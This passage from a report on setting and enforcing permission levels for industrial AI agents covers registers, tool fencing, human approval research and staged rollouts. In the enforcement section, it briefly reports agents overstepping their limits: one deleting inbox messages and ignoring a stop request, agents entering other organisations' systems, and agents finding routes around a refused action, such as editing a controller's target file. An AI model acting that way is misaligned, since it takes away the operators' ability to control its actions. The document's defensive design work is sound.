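Zheng and colleagues, in their July 2026 account of ExxonMobil's framework, describe how a large operator sets limits on agents that it already uses. The company had run a review process for AI projects for two years, with risk questionnaires and trained advisers, and found that it needed updating for agents. The new procedure turns the split between capability and permission into four steps:

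1. Reviewers rate what the system can do, from C1 to C5. The rating caps the permission, so a C3 system can't go above A3.
2. They ask whether the risk at that permission level is acceptable, using the company's existing questionnaires.
3. If it isn't, they consider a lower level.
4. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where the agent only does single tasks that a person starts, the company doesn't deploy the system and redesigns it.

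Behind this is a principle about accountability: an agent should not have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for.

In ExxonMobil's system for repairing drilling data, a supervising agent passes a user's request, such as "find and fix data gaps", to one agent that finds the gap, another that checks the logs for the cause and a third that starts the repair. The designers limit each agent's reasoning to three or four steps because LLMs become less reliable over longer chains. ExxonMobil rates the whole system C4 but holds it at A3, supervised action. A person monitors the results, approves repairs with serious consequences and can reverse them. The company also caps how many times the agents can repeat a step, and keeps logs that nobody can alter. In the four bands, repairs that need approval are at Decide and any others are at Act.

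The advisory system for oil-field engineers also interprets equipment drawings and sensor data, and can run physics calculations to work out what size of equipment a well needs. Conventional software checks its reasoning. ExxonMobil rates the system C3, which would allow it to run at A3, but keeps it at A2, where it only gives advice. The reasons include the largely irreversible actions, the lack of ground truth, and the risk of a failure injuring people or damaging valuable equipment.

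The advisory system is the less capable of the two, but ExxonMobil didn't restrict it for that reason. The procedure leaves the hardest step, judging the risk, to the questionnaire. Zheng and colleagues don't explain how a reviewer should weigh harm, law and reversibility when they imply different levels. The lowest-limit rule covers that case. ExxonMobil also uses capability as a cap, while in the rule above it affects the error rate and therefore the harm limit.

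All of this is ExxonMobil's description of its own work. Zheng and colleagues give no figures for errors, accidents, mistakes that supervisors caught or time that engineers saved, and they leave evaluation to future work. The account is good evidence that a large company can run such a process on real systems, but it doesn't show that the process picked the right levels.

### Splitting a use case

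ExxonMobil expects that some bounded, reversible parts of the advisory system's work could move up to A3 later, while the rest stays at A2. Any company can do the same by splitting a use case. The maximum band for a broad action depends on the worst thing it includes, so separating out a safer part often raises that part's maximum.

The reactor agent, for example, is meant to keep the temperature steady, and most of its changes are tiny. The company could fit a small trim valve beside the main valve on the cooling line. Even fully open or fully closed, the trim valve changes the flow by no more than 3%, and engineers have confirmed that the reactor stays safe at both extremes. If the agent can move only this valve, no error of its own can overheat the reactor. The harm estimate then no longer includes an explosion, and the worst credible result is a slightly off-specification batch. The agent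 can have Act for the trim valve, while changes to the main temperature setting stay at Decide.

This works because the small valve physically can't do what the large one can. Splitting an action only on paper doesn't make it safer. If the company divided temperature changes into "up to 2 degrees" and "larger", small changes could still add up to a dangerous temperature, just as small cuts in cooling flow can. Reviewers should therefore include all parts of such an action in one harm estimate.

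### The register

The company records each decision in a register, with one entry per action. The two entries for the reactor agent follow, with invented details. The reactor makes an industrial solvent, so the rules on medicines don't apply.

| Field | Trim valve | Main temperature setting |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Open or close the trim valve during steady running | Change the reactor's temperature setting during steady running |
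| Maximum band | Act | Decide |
| Harm limit | Act: full travel can't overheat the reactor | Decide: estimated total of 0.000059 explosions a year, against a target of 0.0001 |
| Legal limit | Act: no duty of approval found on 1 October 2026 | Act: same check |
| Reversibility limit | Act: 20 minutes to detect, decide and undo; the batch drifts off specification after 2 hours | Decide: harm can follow within 10 minutes, but the reviewer has a separate gauge |
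| Reason for the maximum | No limit is below Act | Harm and reversibility |
| Owner | Production manager | Process safety manager |
| Limits | 6 moves in 24 hours; stop if the two temperature sensors differ by more than 1 degree | 900 changes a year; the release lapses after 15 minutes; the agent can't alter the controller's temperature limit |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 | 31 December 2026 |

The owner needs the authority to withdraw the permission. The entry should list the owner by role, not just by name, so that it still has an owner when somebody leaves. A later manager can see from the written reason what would have to change before the band could rise; for the main temperature setting, a better model would not be enough.

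The permission applies only within its limits. The figure of 0.000059 is based on 900 changes a year, so the entry is no longer valid at 10,000 a year, even if every change has a release. It also stops being valid if someone removes the reviewer's gauge.

On the expiry date, the agent drops to a lower band the company chose in advance, unless the owner renews the entry. Without an expiry date, a permission granted for a three-month trial can easily still be in force three years later, after the staff, the model and the reactor's product have all changed.

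## Enforcing the band and making human review work

The company has to build an agent's maximum band into the systems around the agent, so that the agent can't exceed it even if it tries. Recording the band in the register doesn't restrict the agent by itself. At Recommend and Decide, safety also depends on a person noticing when the agent is wrong, which software can support but not guarantee.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

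The quickest way to restrict an LLM agent is to write the restriction into its prompt, the instructions it is given. For example, the prompt might tell the agent never to issue a work order without the planner's approval. The agent will usually comply, but if it doesn't, the maintenance system will still accept the order. The agent might fail to comply because it gives the instruction too little weight in a long job, or because it mistakes text in a supplier's document for a new instruction.

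Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had gone beyond their authorised scope and into other organisations' systems.

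An effective limit holds whatever the model does. Safin and Balta describe "tool fencing", which puts the limit inside the tool the agent calls. The tool can restrict which equipment the agent addresses and which values it may send. For example, a speed tool might work only on pump 3 and accept only values from 70% to 90%. If the agent sends a value of 40%, the tool rejects it before anything reaches the motor.

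The company also has to look for other ways the agent could reach a result that the limit is meant to prevent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. The study concerns office and coding assistants, but the same problem applies in a plant. If the speed tool rejects 40% but the agent can edit the file from which the controller loads its targets each night, the agent can get around the limit.

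### Access rights for each band

| Band | What the agent's account can do | What the systems around it must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read plant data; write flags to its own log | Any other write |
| Recommend | Read plant data; post proposals on a separate page | Any change to orders, schedules or equipment |
| Decide | Prepare a draft for release | Release by the agent, or a change after release |
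| Act | Carry out listed actions | Anything off the list or outside the limits |

Agents at the Observe and Recommend levels need read-only credentials for the plant's systems. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out, so the AI has no standing connection back in. For example, the plant could copy the pump's vibration readings to a database on the business network every minute. An agent that reads the copy has no path to the motor, even if an attacker takes over the agent.

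An agent needs the same access to report a vibration as to suggest a repair, so credentials don't separate Observe from Recommend. The company can separate them through the form the agent fills in. At Observe, the form has fields for the equipment, the reading and the time, but none for a proposed action.

At Decide, the agent writes a staged draft, and a person releases it with a login that the agent can't use. The release must apply to exactly what the person saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the reviewer the recorded details of the action, not the agent's paraphrase, and checking again if those details change. If the agent changes the pump number after the planner has approved the order, the approval should lapse.

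### Extra controls for Act

Some companies are already testing agents at the Act level on live processes. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, describes a pilot at Borouge's Ruwais site in which an agent identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. Ford wrote the article for Honeywell, a partner in the pilot, and gives no error rates. He calls for explicit rules on what AI may execute and when people or existing automation take precedence.

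Those rules need an order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) puts prohibitions first, then permissions, and sends whatever is left to a person. For the agent that moves a reactor's small trim valve, ordinary software could run these checks on every request:

1. Does a rule forbid the action? A request to change the controller's temperature limit stops here.
2. Is the action on the allowed list and within its limits? The software confirms that the reactor is in steady running, that the agent has made fewer than six moves in 24 hours, and that the two temperature sensors agree to within 1 degree.
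3. If neither applies, does the register allow a person to release it? If so, the request waits for that person. Otherwise, the software refuses it.

The second step sets three kinds of limit: a list of actions, a rate and a safe operating range. The software should read the temperature from the sensors, because the agent may be wrong about the reactor's state. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. The check therefore has to run without waiting for a person.

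Engineers should decide by hand which rule covers each tool. Yan tested an LLM that sorted tools by their consequences, such as deleting or spending. Its labels exactly matched human reviewers' labels for 69 of 100 tools it had not seen before. The set was deliberately difficult, but a confident mistake could put a dangerous tool under a permissive rule. A plant agent usually needs few enough tools that engineers can label them all.

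The agent also needs its own identity in the logs, which CISA and ASD's ACSC say should differ from ordinary user and machine identities. If it uses the planner's login, the log will attribute the agent's work orders to the planner, and nobody will be able to count the agent's errors. Staff might not keep such records on their own initiative. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions.

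Finally, the company has to test the fallback to conventional automation or manual work. Staff could disconnect the trim-valve agent during a quiet shift and check that the valve moves to a safe position, the main controller holds the temperature and the operator can see any unfinished requests. The switch to the fallback must not depend on the agent, because a faulty agent may not shut itself down when instructed.

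Even perfect limits let some mistakes through. A work order to dismantle a healthy pump can be on the allowed list, within budget and correctly formatted. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the participants had asked. To catch that kind of error, a reviewer has to know what the job was for.

### Do people notice when automation fails?

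Research on this question is much older than LLM agents. In 2014 a group that included Christopher Wickens and Linda Onnasch published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The group found that more automation helped while the automation worked and made things worse when it failed. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, calls this pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

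The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by people's performance, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (nine experiments). Situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing, also tended to fall as automation rose (−0.29).

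The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to helping select an action, which is the step up from Observe in the four bands. The averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. One explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation.

Plant managers should read these figures cautiously. They come from rankings, so they show how consistent the effect was but not how large. The −0.90 figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments. Most participants were students, and taking over from broken automation is a different task from spotting one wrong work order in a queue of good ones.

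In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reanalysed four earlier studies from nuclear control-room simulators, looking for the same trade-off, and mostly didn't find it. In one study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power while operators stepped in after failures. The researchers expected operators to lose track of events and found 17 probable cases of this, but not the drop in performance they had predicted.

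Another of the four studies compared degrees of automation in carrying out written procedures. Automation made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on failure handling, situation awareness or workload. The participants worked alone. The slides describe them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

The strongest of the four studies, Jamieson and Skraaning's (2020) *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews on realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. It reports that situation awareness rose with more automation, and that the expected effects on workload and on performance when automation failed did not appear.

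Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failure was a valve that didn't close, while the automated procedure system kept working, and good automation might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The study also didn't measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition. To measure awareness, the researchers asked which readings mattered, not what the readings were. The crews reported more difficulty keeping up with events at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

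These objections are convincing about that experiment, but they don't show that the effect exists in real control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. A company therefore has to measure how its own reviewers perform, because it can't assume either that experienced staff are immune or that they will fail.

Moving from Decide to Act may not make the operator's job easier. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* compares a system that waits for consent, as in Decide, with one that goes ahead unless the operator objects, as in Act. At the higher level of automation, people responded faster to a second task, a sign of spare attention, but their own ratings and their heart-rate variability indicated a higher workload.

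### People approving agents' actions

In a more recent experiment, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each on an agent's approval requests. Half the requests were unsafe because they broke a restriction the user had set at the start, such as an instruction to send an auditor only summary totals. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
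|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Better information considerably reduced unsafe approvals, but people using the best screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two rows is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People also refused slightly more safe requests as the screens improved, so some of the gain may come from greater suspicion of all requests.

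In a plant, the results could easily be worse. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, while a planner might see one unsafe request in 200 and get used to approving. On the other hand, the planner knows the pumps and would have to live with the consequences of a mistake.

Yan tested whether people supervise an agent better if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group reviewed each action themselves, another had an AI model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules for which actions the agent could take, had to ask about, or must never take.

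The standing rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than having people review every action. The 35 people set four rules each, chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, and then approved most of what the agent asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, a person had approved 133. Those 148 were about 60% of the 245 unwanted actions the group faced, so the 20-point difference implies that roughly 40% went through when people reviewed every action. Fewer requests don't automatically lead to more careful decisions, although the three designs differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

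Reports from everyday use suggest why people approve so readily. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. An operator asked to approve "run sequence 14" can't tell what it will do either, unless the screen lists the steps. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time.

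Showing reviewers more of the agent's work only partly solves the problem. A presentation hosted by NASA recommends transparency as a way to soften the lumberjack effect. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three user studies that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a detailed list of an agent's steps. A new screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Reviewers' feelings about a screen can therefore mislead a company about whether it makes reviews more accurate.

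Some errors never reach an approval screen. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and finds that an approval step would have missed some of the incidents. For example, an agent at Observe that fails to flag a vibrating pump leaves the planner with nothing to review.

### How many approvals one person can handle

Control rooms have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The ISA-18.2 standard and the EEMUA 191 guide, widely used in alarm management, treat an average of about one alarm every 10 minutes as very likely acceptable for one operator, and about two every 10 minutes as the most an operator can manage. These rates equal about six to 12 alarms an hour, or 48 to 96 in an eight-hour shift.

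These figures are a rough ceiling for approvals. The planner described earlier, who gets 120 work orders in a shift, has to handle 15 an hour, which is over the ceiling. Review time can lower the ceiling further. At five minutes each, six approvals take half of every hour and 12 take all of it.

Approvals also compete with alarms for an operator's attention. If an operator already handles four alarms an hour, the lower figure leaves room for two approvals an hour, or 80 in a 40-hour week. An agent that produces 200 a week would need three such operators, or someone who isn't watching alarms. Averages can also understate the load at the worst moments. When a cooling pump trips, alarms and requests from several agents are likely to arrive together, so the company should decide beforehand which requests can wait.

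Nobody has shown that the alarm figures apply to approvals. An alarm usually means something is wrong, while most approval requests are fine, so reviewers' attention may fade sooner. A company should treat the figures as a starting point and reduce reviewers' load if they start to miss errors.

### What review has to catch to pay for itself

Suppose an agent at Decide prepares 200 actions a week, and 0.5% of them are wrong. Each uncaught error costs €2,000. A reviewer spends five minutes on each action and costs €60 an hour.

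- Expected loss without review: 200 × 0.005 × €2,000 = €2,000 a week
- Cost of review: 200 × 5 minutes = 1,000 minutes, or €1,000 a week
- Catch rate needed to break even: €1,000 / €2,000 = 50%

Review therefore pays only if it catches more than half of the errors. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the volunteers who saw a full log caught 67.5%. At that rate, the reviewer would prevent €1,350 of losses a week, €350 more than the review costs.

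Wrong refusals could easily outweigh that gain. The same volunteers refused 12.5% of safe requests, which would be about 25 of the 199 good actions each week. If each refusal costs €20 in delay and rework, that adds €500 a week, and the company loses about €150 a week overall by reviewing.

The case for reviewing everything weakens further if the agent becomes more accurate. If the error rate halves to 0.25%, the expected loss falls to €1,000 a week, and even a reviewer who catches every error only breaks even.

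Reviewing fewer actions can produce a larger net gain. Suppose fixed rules pick out 40 of the 200, such as expensive jobs and work on equipment new to the agent, and these contain 80% of the errors. Reviewing them costs €200. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors in that group, the saving is 0.8 × 0.6 × €2,000 = €960, a net gain of €760. Reviewing all 200 at the same catch rate gains only €200.

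The other 160 actions would then be at Act, so the company can do this only if the maximum band for those actions allows it. Software should choose the 40 by rules set in advance, not by the agent's confidence. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys ways of asking for approval and finds that screening by risk is the only one claimed to offer both high security and low fatigue. It also finds that no product in use had adopted this method, so the company has little practice to copy.

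Cost also can't override the legal or harm limit. If the law requires a person's approval, the company has to pay for the review whether or not it saves money. For the reactor's main temperature setting, the risk target, rather than cost, determines the minimum catch rate. Without review, the estimated total is 0.00014 explosions a year, of which the agent contributes 0.00009. Reviewers would have to catch at least 45% of the dangerous changes to bring the total below 0.0001, and the rate assumed in the register is 90%.

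### Signs that review is failing

| Sign | Why it may be harmless | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves almost everything | At a 0.5% error rate, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% | Plant errors and see whether the reviewer catches them |
| Decisions take a few seconds | Some actions are simple | Compare with the time needed to read the evidence |
| Nobody opens the sensor readings | The summary may be enough | Ask the reviewer to record one independent check |
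| Reviews get faster as the queue grows | Similar orders may arrive together | Cap the queue and let the rest wait |
| The reviewer misses planted errors | There is no harmless explanation | Change the review or lower the band |

A planted, or seeded, error is an incorrect order that the company deliberately puts in the queue, such as a bearing change with the wrong pump number. The maintenance system must refuse to issue the order even if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when.

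A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so the company still doesn't know whether the rate is above the 50% needed to break even. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Collecting 100 errors would take almost two years at one real error a week, but 20 weeks if the company seeds five a week.

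Seeding five errors a week also raises the share of wrong orders from 0.5% to about 3%, and reviewers who find errors more often are likely to look harder. The measured catch rate may therefore not last after seeding stops, which is a good reason to keep seeding permanently.

The most reliable remedy is to leave reviewers fewer errors to catch. Ordinary software can compare the pump number on the order with the number on the vibration sensor, so reviewers don't have to. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that traced where an agent's data came from and blocked actions that broke the user's restriction or lacked enough evidence. With one agent, it cut the unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. The monitor had an explicit restriction to check against, which a plant won't have for every kind of error.

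For the actions that remain, the screen should state the consequence and link to the evidence. A planner can see a reason to object more easily in "this takes the only running cooling pump out of service for six hours" than in "Release work order 4417". But one consequence line won't show everything. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers with the consequence screen approved 7 unsafe requests out of 30, the same number as those with the log.

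The company should also set review rules for the whole team. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that the autonomy people gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities, so the same work order might get a careful check on one shift and none on the next. It also found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. A person who both monitors an agent and approves its actions should therefore not count as two separate safeguards.

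Reviewers lose the ability to judge a schedule if they never make one. On a sample of jobs, the planner can choose a date before seeing the agent's choice. This takes longer, but it makes the planner think about the job and provides an independent date to compare with the agent's. The planner could also build the whole schedule by hand one week in every eight. If that takes two days longer than it did before the company started using the agent, the company knows its manual fallback is getting worse while there is still time to practise.

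## Raising and lowering a band on evidence

A new agent should start below its maximum band, because nobody yet knows how often it will be wrong in this particular plant. The company can find out by giving the agent a little authority and checking the results, then extend that authority if the results are good. Where the harm limit sets the maximum, the same evidence can also change the maximum.

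### Five steps up to Act

The suggested sequence below uses the agent that adjusts a reactor's trim valve as its example. The agent makes about 40 moves a week, and its maximum band is Act. A company could divide the steps differently.

| Step | What the agent does | What the company measures | Who signs before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Chooses moves for past situations | Wrong moves, broken limits, behaviour during old faults | Process engineer |
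| Shadow mode | Chooses moves on live data, and nobody carries them out | Disagreements with operators and who was right; late or missing data | Process engineer and shift supervisor |
| Recommend | Proposes moves to the operator | Overrides, the reason for each, and the results of accepted moves | Production manager and process safety manager |
| Act on a small set of actions | Makes small moves, on day shifts only | Off-specification batches, refused requests, time taken to notice errors | The same two managers |
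| Wider Act | Uses its whole permission | The same, plus the triggers for lowering the band | The same two managers, at each expiry date |

If the maximum is Decide, the sequence ends with the agent choosing each move and an operator releasing it. At every step, the team or supplier that built the agent provides results, but someone else should sign off so that the builders don't approve their own work.

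A model can do well in offline tests and still be useless for choosing actions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI system that ran the cooling plant of large buildings. Early versions predicted energy use well, but their predictions often did not depend on the actions being compared. The conventional controller had made many of the same choices throughout the historical data, so a model could predict well without learning what any choice did. The team found the fault by changing one action at a time, for example from two chillers to one, and checking whether the prediction changed as engineers expected. A plant could test the trim-valve agent in a similar way, by raising the temperature in an old set of readings and checking that the agent chooses more cooling.

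Shadow mode tests whether the agent can handle live data, including gaps and late readings, at no risk to the reactor. Its band is Observe because the operators see no proposals. Its main weakness is that the agent's choices are never carried out, so their results can't be observed. If the agent would have opened the valve at 10:00 and the operator waited, the temperature at 11:00 shows only the result of waiting. An engineer therefore has to judge which choice was better when the two disagree, preferably without knowing which one was the agent's.

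At Recommend, the company can see the results of the moves that operators accept. When operators override the agent, their reasons matter more than the number of overrides. An operator might override a move because it was dangerous, because the agent lacked information about a delivery, or out of habit. The company would have to fix the agent in the first case and its data in the second, but the third may require no change to the agent.

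The first actions at Act should be easy to check and correct. Logbook updates, one of the early uses that TeckNexus attributes to Honeywell, would qualify. For equipment, the company can start with a narrow range of settings and widen it later.

### How many clean cases a claim needs

Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's moves are wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent moves is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

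(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean moves.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean cases needed | Time at 40 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 7.5 weeks |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 75 weeks |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 750 weeks, or more than 14 years |

The company can still support the claim after a single failure, but the bound rises to about 4.7/n. It would then need about 4,700 moves in total, which would take almost 120 weeks.

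Few plants will wait that long, and for some actions they don't need to. Operators have two hours to correct a wrong move of the trim valve before it harms the batch, so the company might accept a bound of 1 in 100 for its first small set of actions at Act.

For the main temperature setting, the harm estimate assumed that one change in 10,000 would be dangerous, which is much harder to show by counting. At 900 changes a year, the company would need 33 years without a dangerous change. After one such year, the upper bound on the rate is 1 in 300, which is 33 times the assumed rate. With that figure, the estimated risk of an explosion would exceed the target even at Decide. The company therefore needs another reason to assume the lower rate, such as separate software that rejects large changes before they reach the reviewer. If it has none, it should lower the band.

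### Why a clean record can mislead

The formula assumes independent cases, but an agent's errors often share a cause. If a faulty sensor would make every move in a batch wrong, the company should count batches instead of moves. At one batch a week, 75 weeks provide 75 cases, so the bound is 3/75, or 4% of batches. This is much weaker evidence than 3,000 clean moves seem to offer.

A case also counts as clean if the agent failed and nobody noticed. If the plant's checks catch half of all wrong moves, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean cases doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

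Conditions can change while cases are being counted. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, cleaning a heat exchanger immediately made a chiller more efficient, and sensors drifted until someone recalibrated them. Engineers also changed the controller between the AI and the equipment several times during the trial. A short record may cover only one season, but a 75-week record probably includes several changes to the plant, so its early cases come from equipment that has since changed.

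An error that happens once in 5,000 moves has about a 55% chance of not occurring in 3,000. If such a rare error is severe, waiting longer is a poor way to find it, so the company should create the conditions for it in a simulator, for example by failing a sensor and tripping a cooling pump at the same moment.

Agreement with operators is also a poor measure of whether an agent is right. If operators choose the wrong move 5% of the time and the agent always agrees with them, the agent is wrong 5% of the time too. When an agent disagrees, it may have found a better move. Operators in Google's data centres, for example, learned from an AI system's recommendations to spread the cooling load over more equipment. Reviewers should check both choices against a later measurement, such as the temperature an hour after the move.

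Finally, the count of clean cases restarts with each new model version, because the earlier cases are evidence about the old one. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so no version could build up a long record. They decided whether to deploy a new version mainly by using a combined score from tests of the model's reactions. Such a score is a sensible check on a controller that has firm limits and a working fallback, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails.

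A company with an LLM agent can ask its supplier to keep the version fixed for an agreed period. When a new version arrives, the company can test it on old cases and then run it in shadow mode beside the current one. To save work, engineers can concentrate on the cases where the two versions differ, but they should also check some where the versions agree, in case both are wrong.

### Controllers that moved from advice to control

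In the best-documented cases of AI moving to direct control of equipment, the AI was a narrow learned controller. In one of Luo and colleagues' buildings, it could set 12 values, such as the number of pumps running, each within a fixed range. It could not read a manual, email a supplier or invent a new kind of action. An LLM agent may be able to do all of these, so the controllers' results are weak evidence of its reliability, although companies can apply the same methods to it.

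#### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. DeepMind announced a 40% reduction in the cooling bill. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the system later began to manage the cooling at several data centres directly.

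*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators asked for the AI to control cooling directly because carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Every five minutes, the new system takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how possible actions would affect energy use. It discards low-confidence actions and any that break the operators' safety limits. The local control system then checks the chosen actions against its own limits. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the plant returns smoothly to conventional rules.

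Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller energy savings. When direct control began, efficiency was 12% better than in the past, and nine months later it was about 30% better. Gamble and Gao, who worked on the project, compare performance before and after the change, so other changes at the data centres may explain part of the gain. They publish no error rate.

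#### Two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, which makes building controls, to run a better comparison. They tested a similar system for three months each at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran on alternate days. The team excluded data from the first two hours after each switch to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. It then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

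The AI cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other. It stayed within the temperature and flow limits about as often as the conventional controller, which engineers had tuned before the test. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment had less spare capacity. A plant that tested an agent only in mild weather could therefore overestimate its savings in hot weather.

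The trials also tested the limits. The AI had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the plant's readings, and the building managers had never had to write down such a list before. Some of the limits conflicted, and when they left the AI with no permitted action, it handed control back. Such faults do much less damage if they are found in a supervised trial than after the company has granted wider authority.

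The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, so this is again the developers' account, though others can examine the design. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout.

#### A distillation column

The clearest example from a chemical plant comes from a joint announcement by Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and its customer JSR. They reported that AI had controlled a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). Conventional control had not worked well enough on this column, so experienced operators had been setting its valves by hand.

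The companies first prepared for about 17 months. The AI learned on a simulator by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries actions and receives a score for the results. The companies then checked the model against past operating data, including periods with problems, and later against live data, asking whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators also entered the AI's valve positions by hand before it took control. Of the four bands, this step fits Recommend if operators were free to choose other positions, and Decide if they could only accept or refuse. Throughout the trial, the plant kept its existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and had a planned response to AI malfunctions. Yokogawa built the AI, and JSR evaluated safety.

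The companies reported that the column made only good product and needed essentially no human intervention. This is an achievement, but 35 days is a short record. If each day counts as one independent case, 35 days without a failure put the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/35, or 9% of days.

The AI later ran for almost a year, which brings the bound to about 1% of days if every day was clean. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted it, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. However, Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether this was the same model. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the plant's maintenance shutdown, while the later customer story says a new, more stable version started in April 2022. If the version changed, the count should have restarted with the new version.

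#### Deployments since 2025

Yokogawa (2025) reported that several of its AI agents now control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. These agents are also reinforcement-learning controllers, which the company trained on a simulator and then introduced in three phases. In the first results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gas, and about 5% less power. A detailed evaluation was still under way when the company announced these results.

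The evidence from Borouge's plant at Ruwais, where an agent corrected abnormal situations in a live process, is thinner. Process Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations*, based on a company press release, gives efficiency gains of up to 20% as a potential, not a measured result. Honeywell (2026), Borouge's partner, said Borouge would do more work to demonstrate the potential of autonomous operations and would assess opportunities to extend the technology. Ford presents the pilot as the furthest step in a gradual progression, but doesn't say whether the agent used an LLM.

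Other plants have benefited from AI without moving beyond Recommend. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, uses AI models to suggest operating conditions to its staff. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard with the models' suggestions in late 2024. Evonik is developing an automatic link to the control system. Before switching it on, the company could estimate how much more steam the link would save, because only that extra saving supports a move to Act.

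LLM agents have much less of a track record in this kind of work. Ren and colleagues find that current methods are still limited in process decisions and control. ExxonMobil's agent system for repairing drilling data already acts under supervision. Zheng and colleagues note that a company could instead limit such a system to advice at first, then allow supervised action as its rollback tools mature and confidence grows. They don't specify how much evidence this would take.

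### When to lower a band

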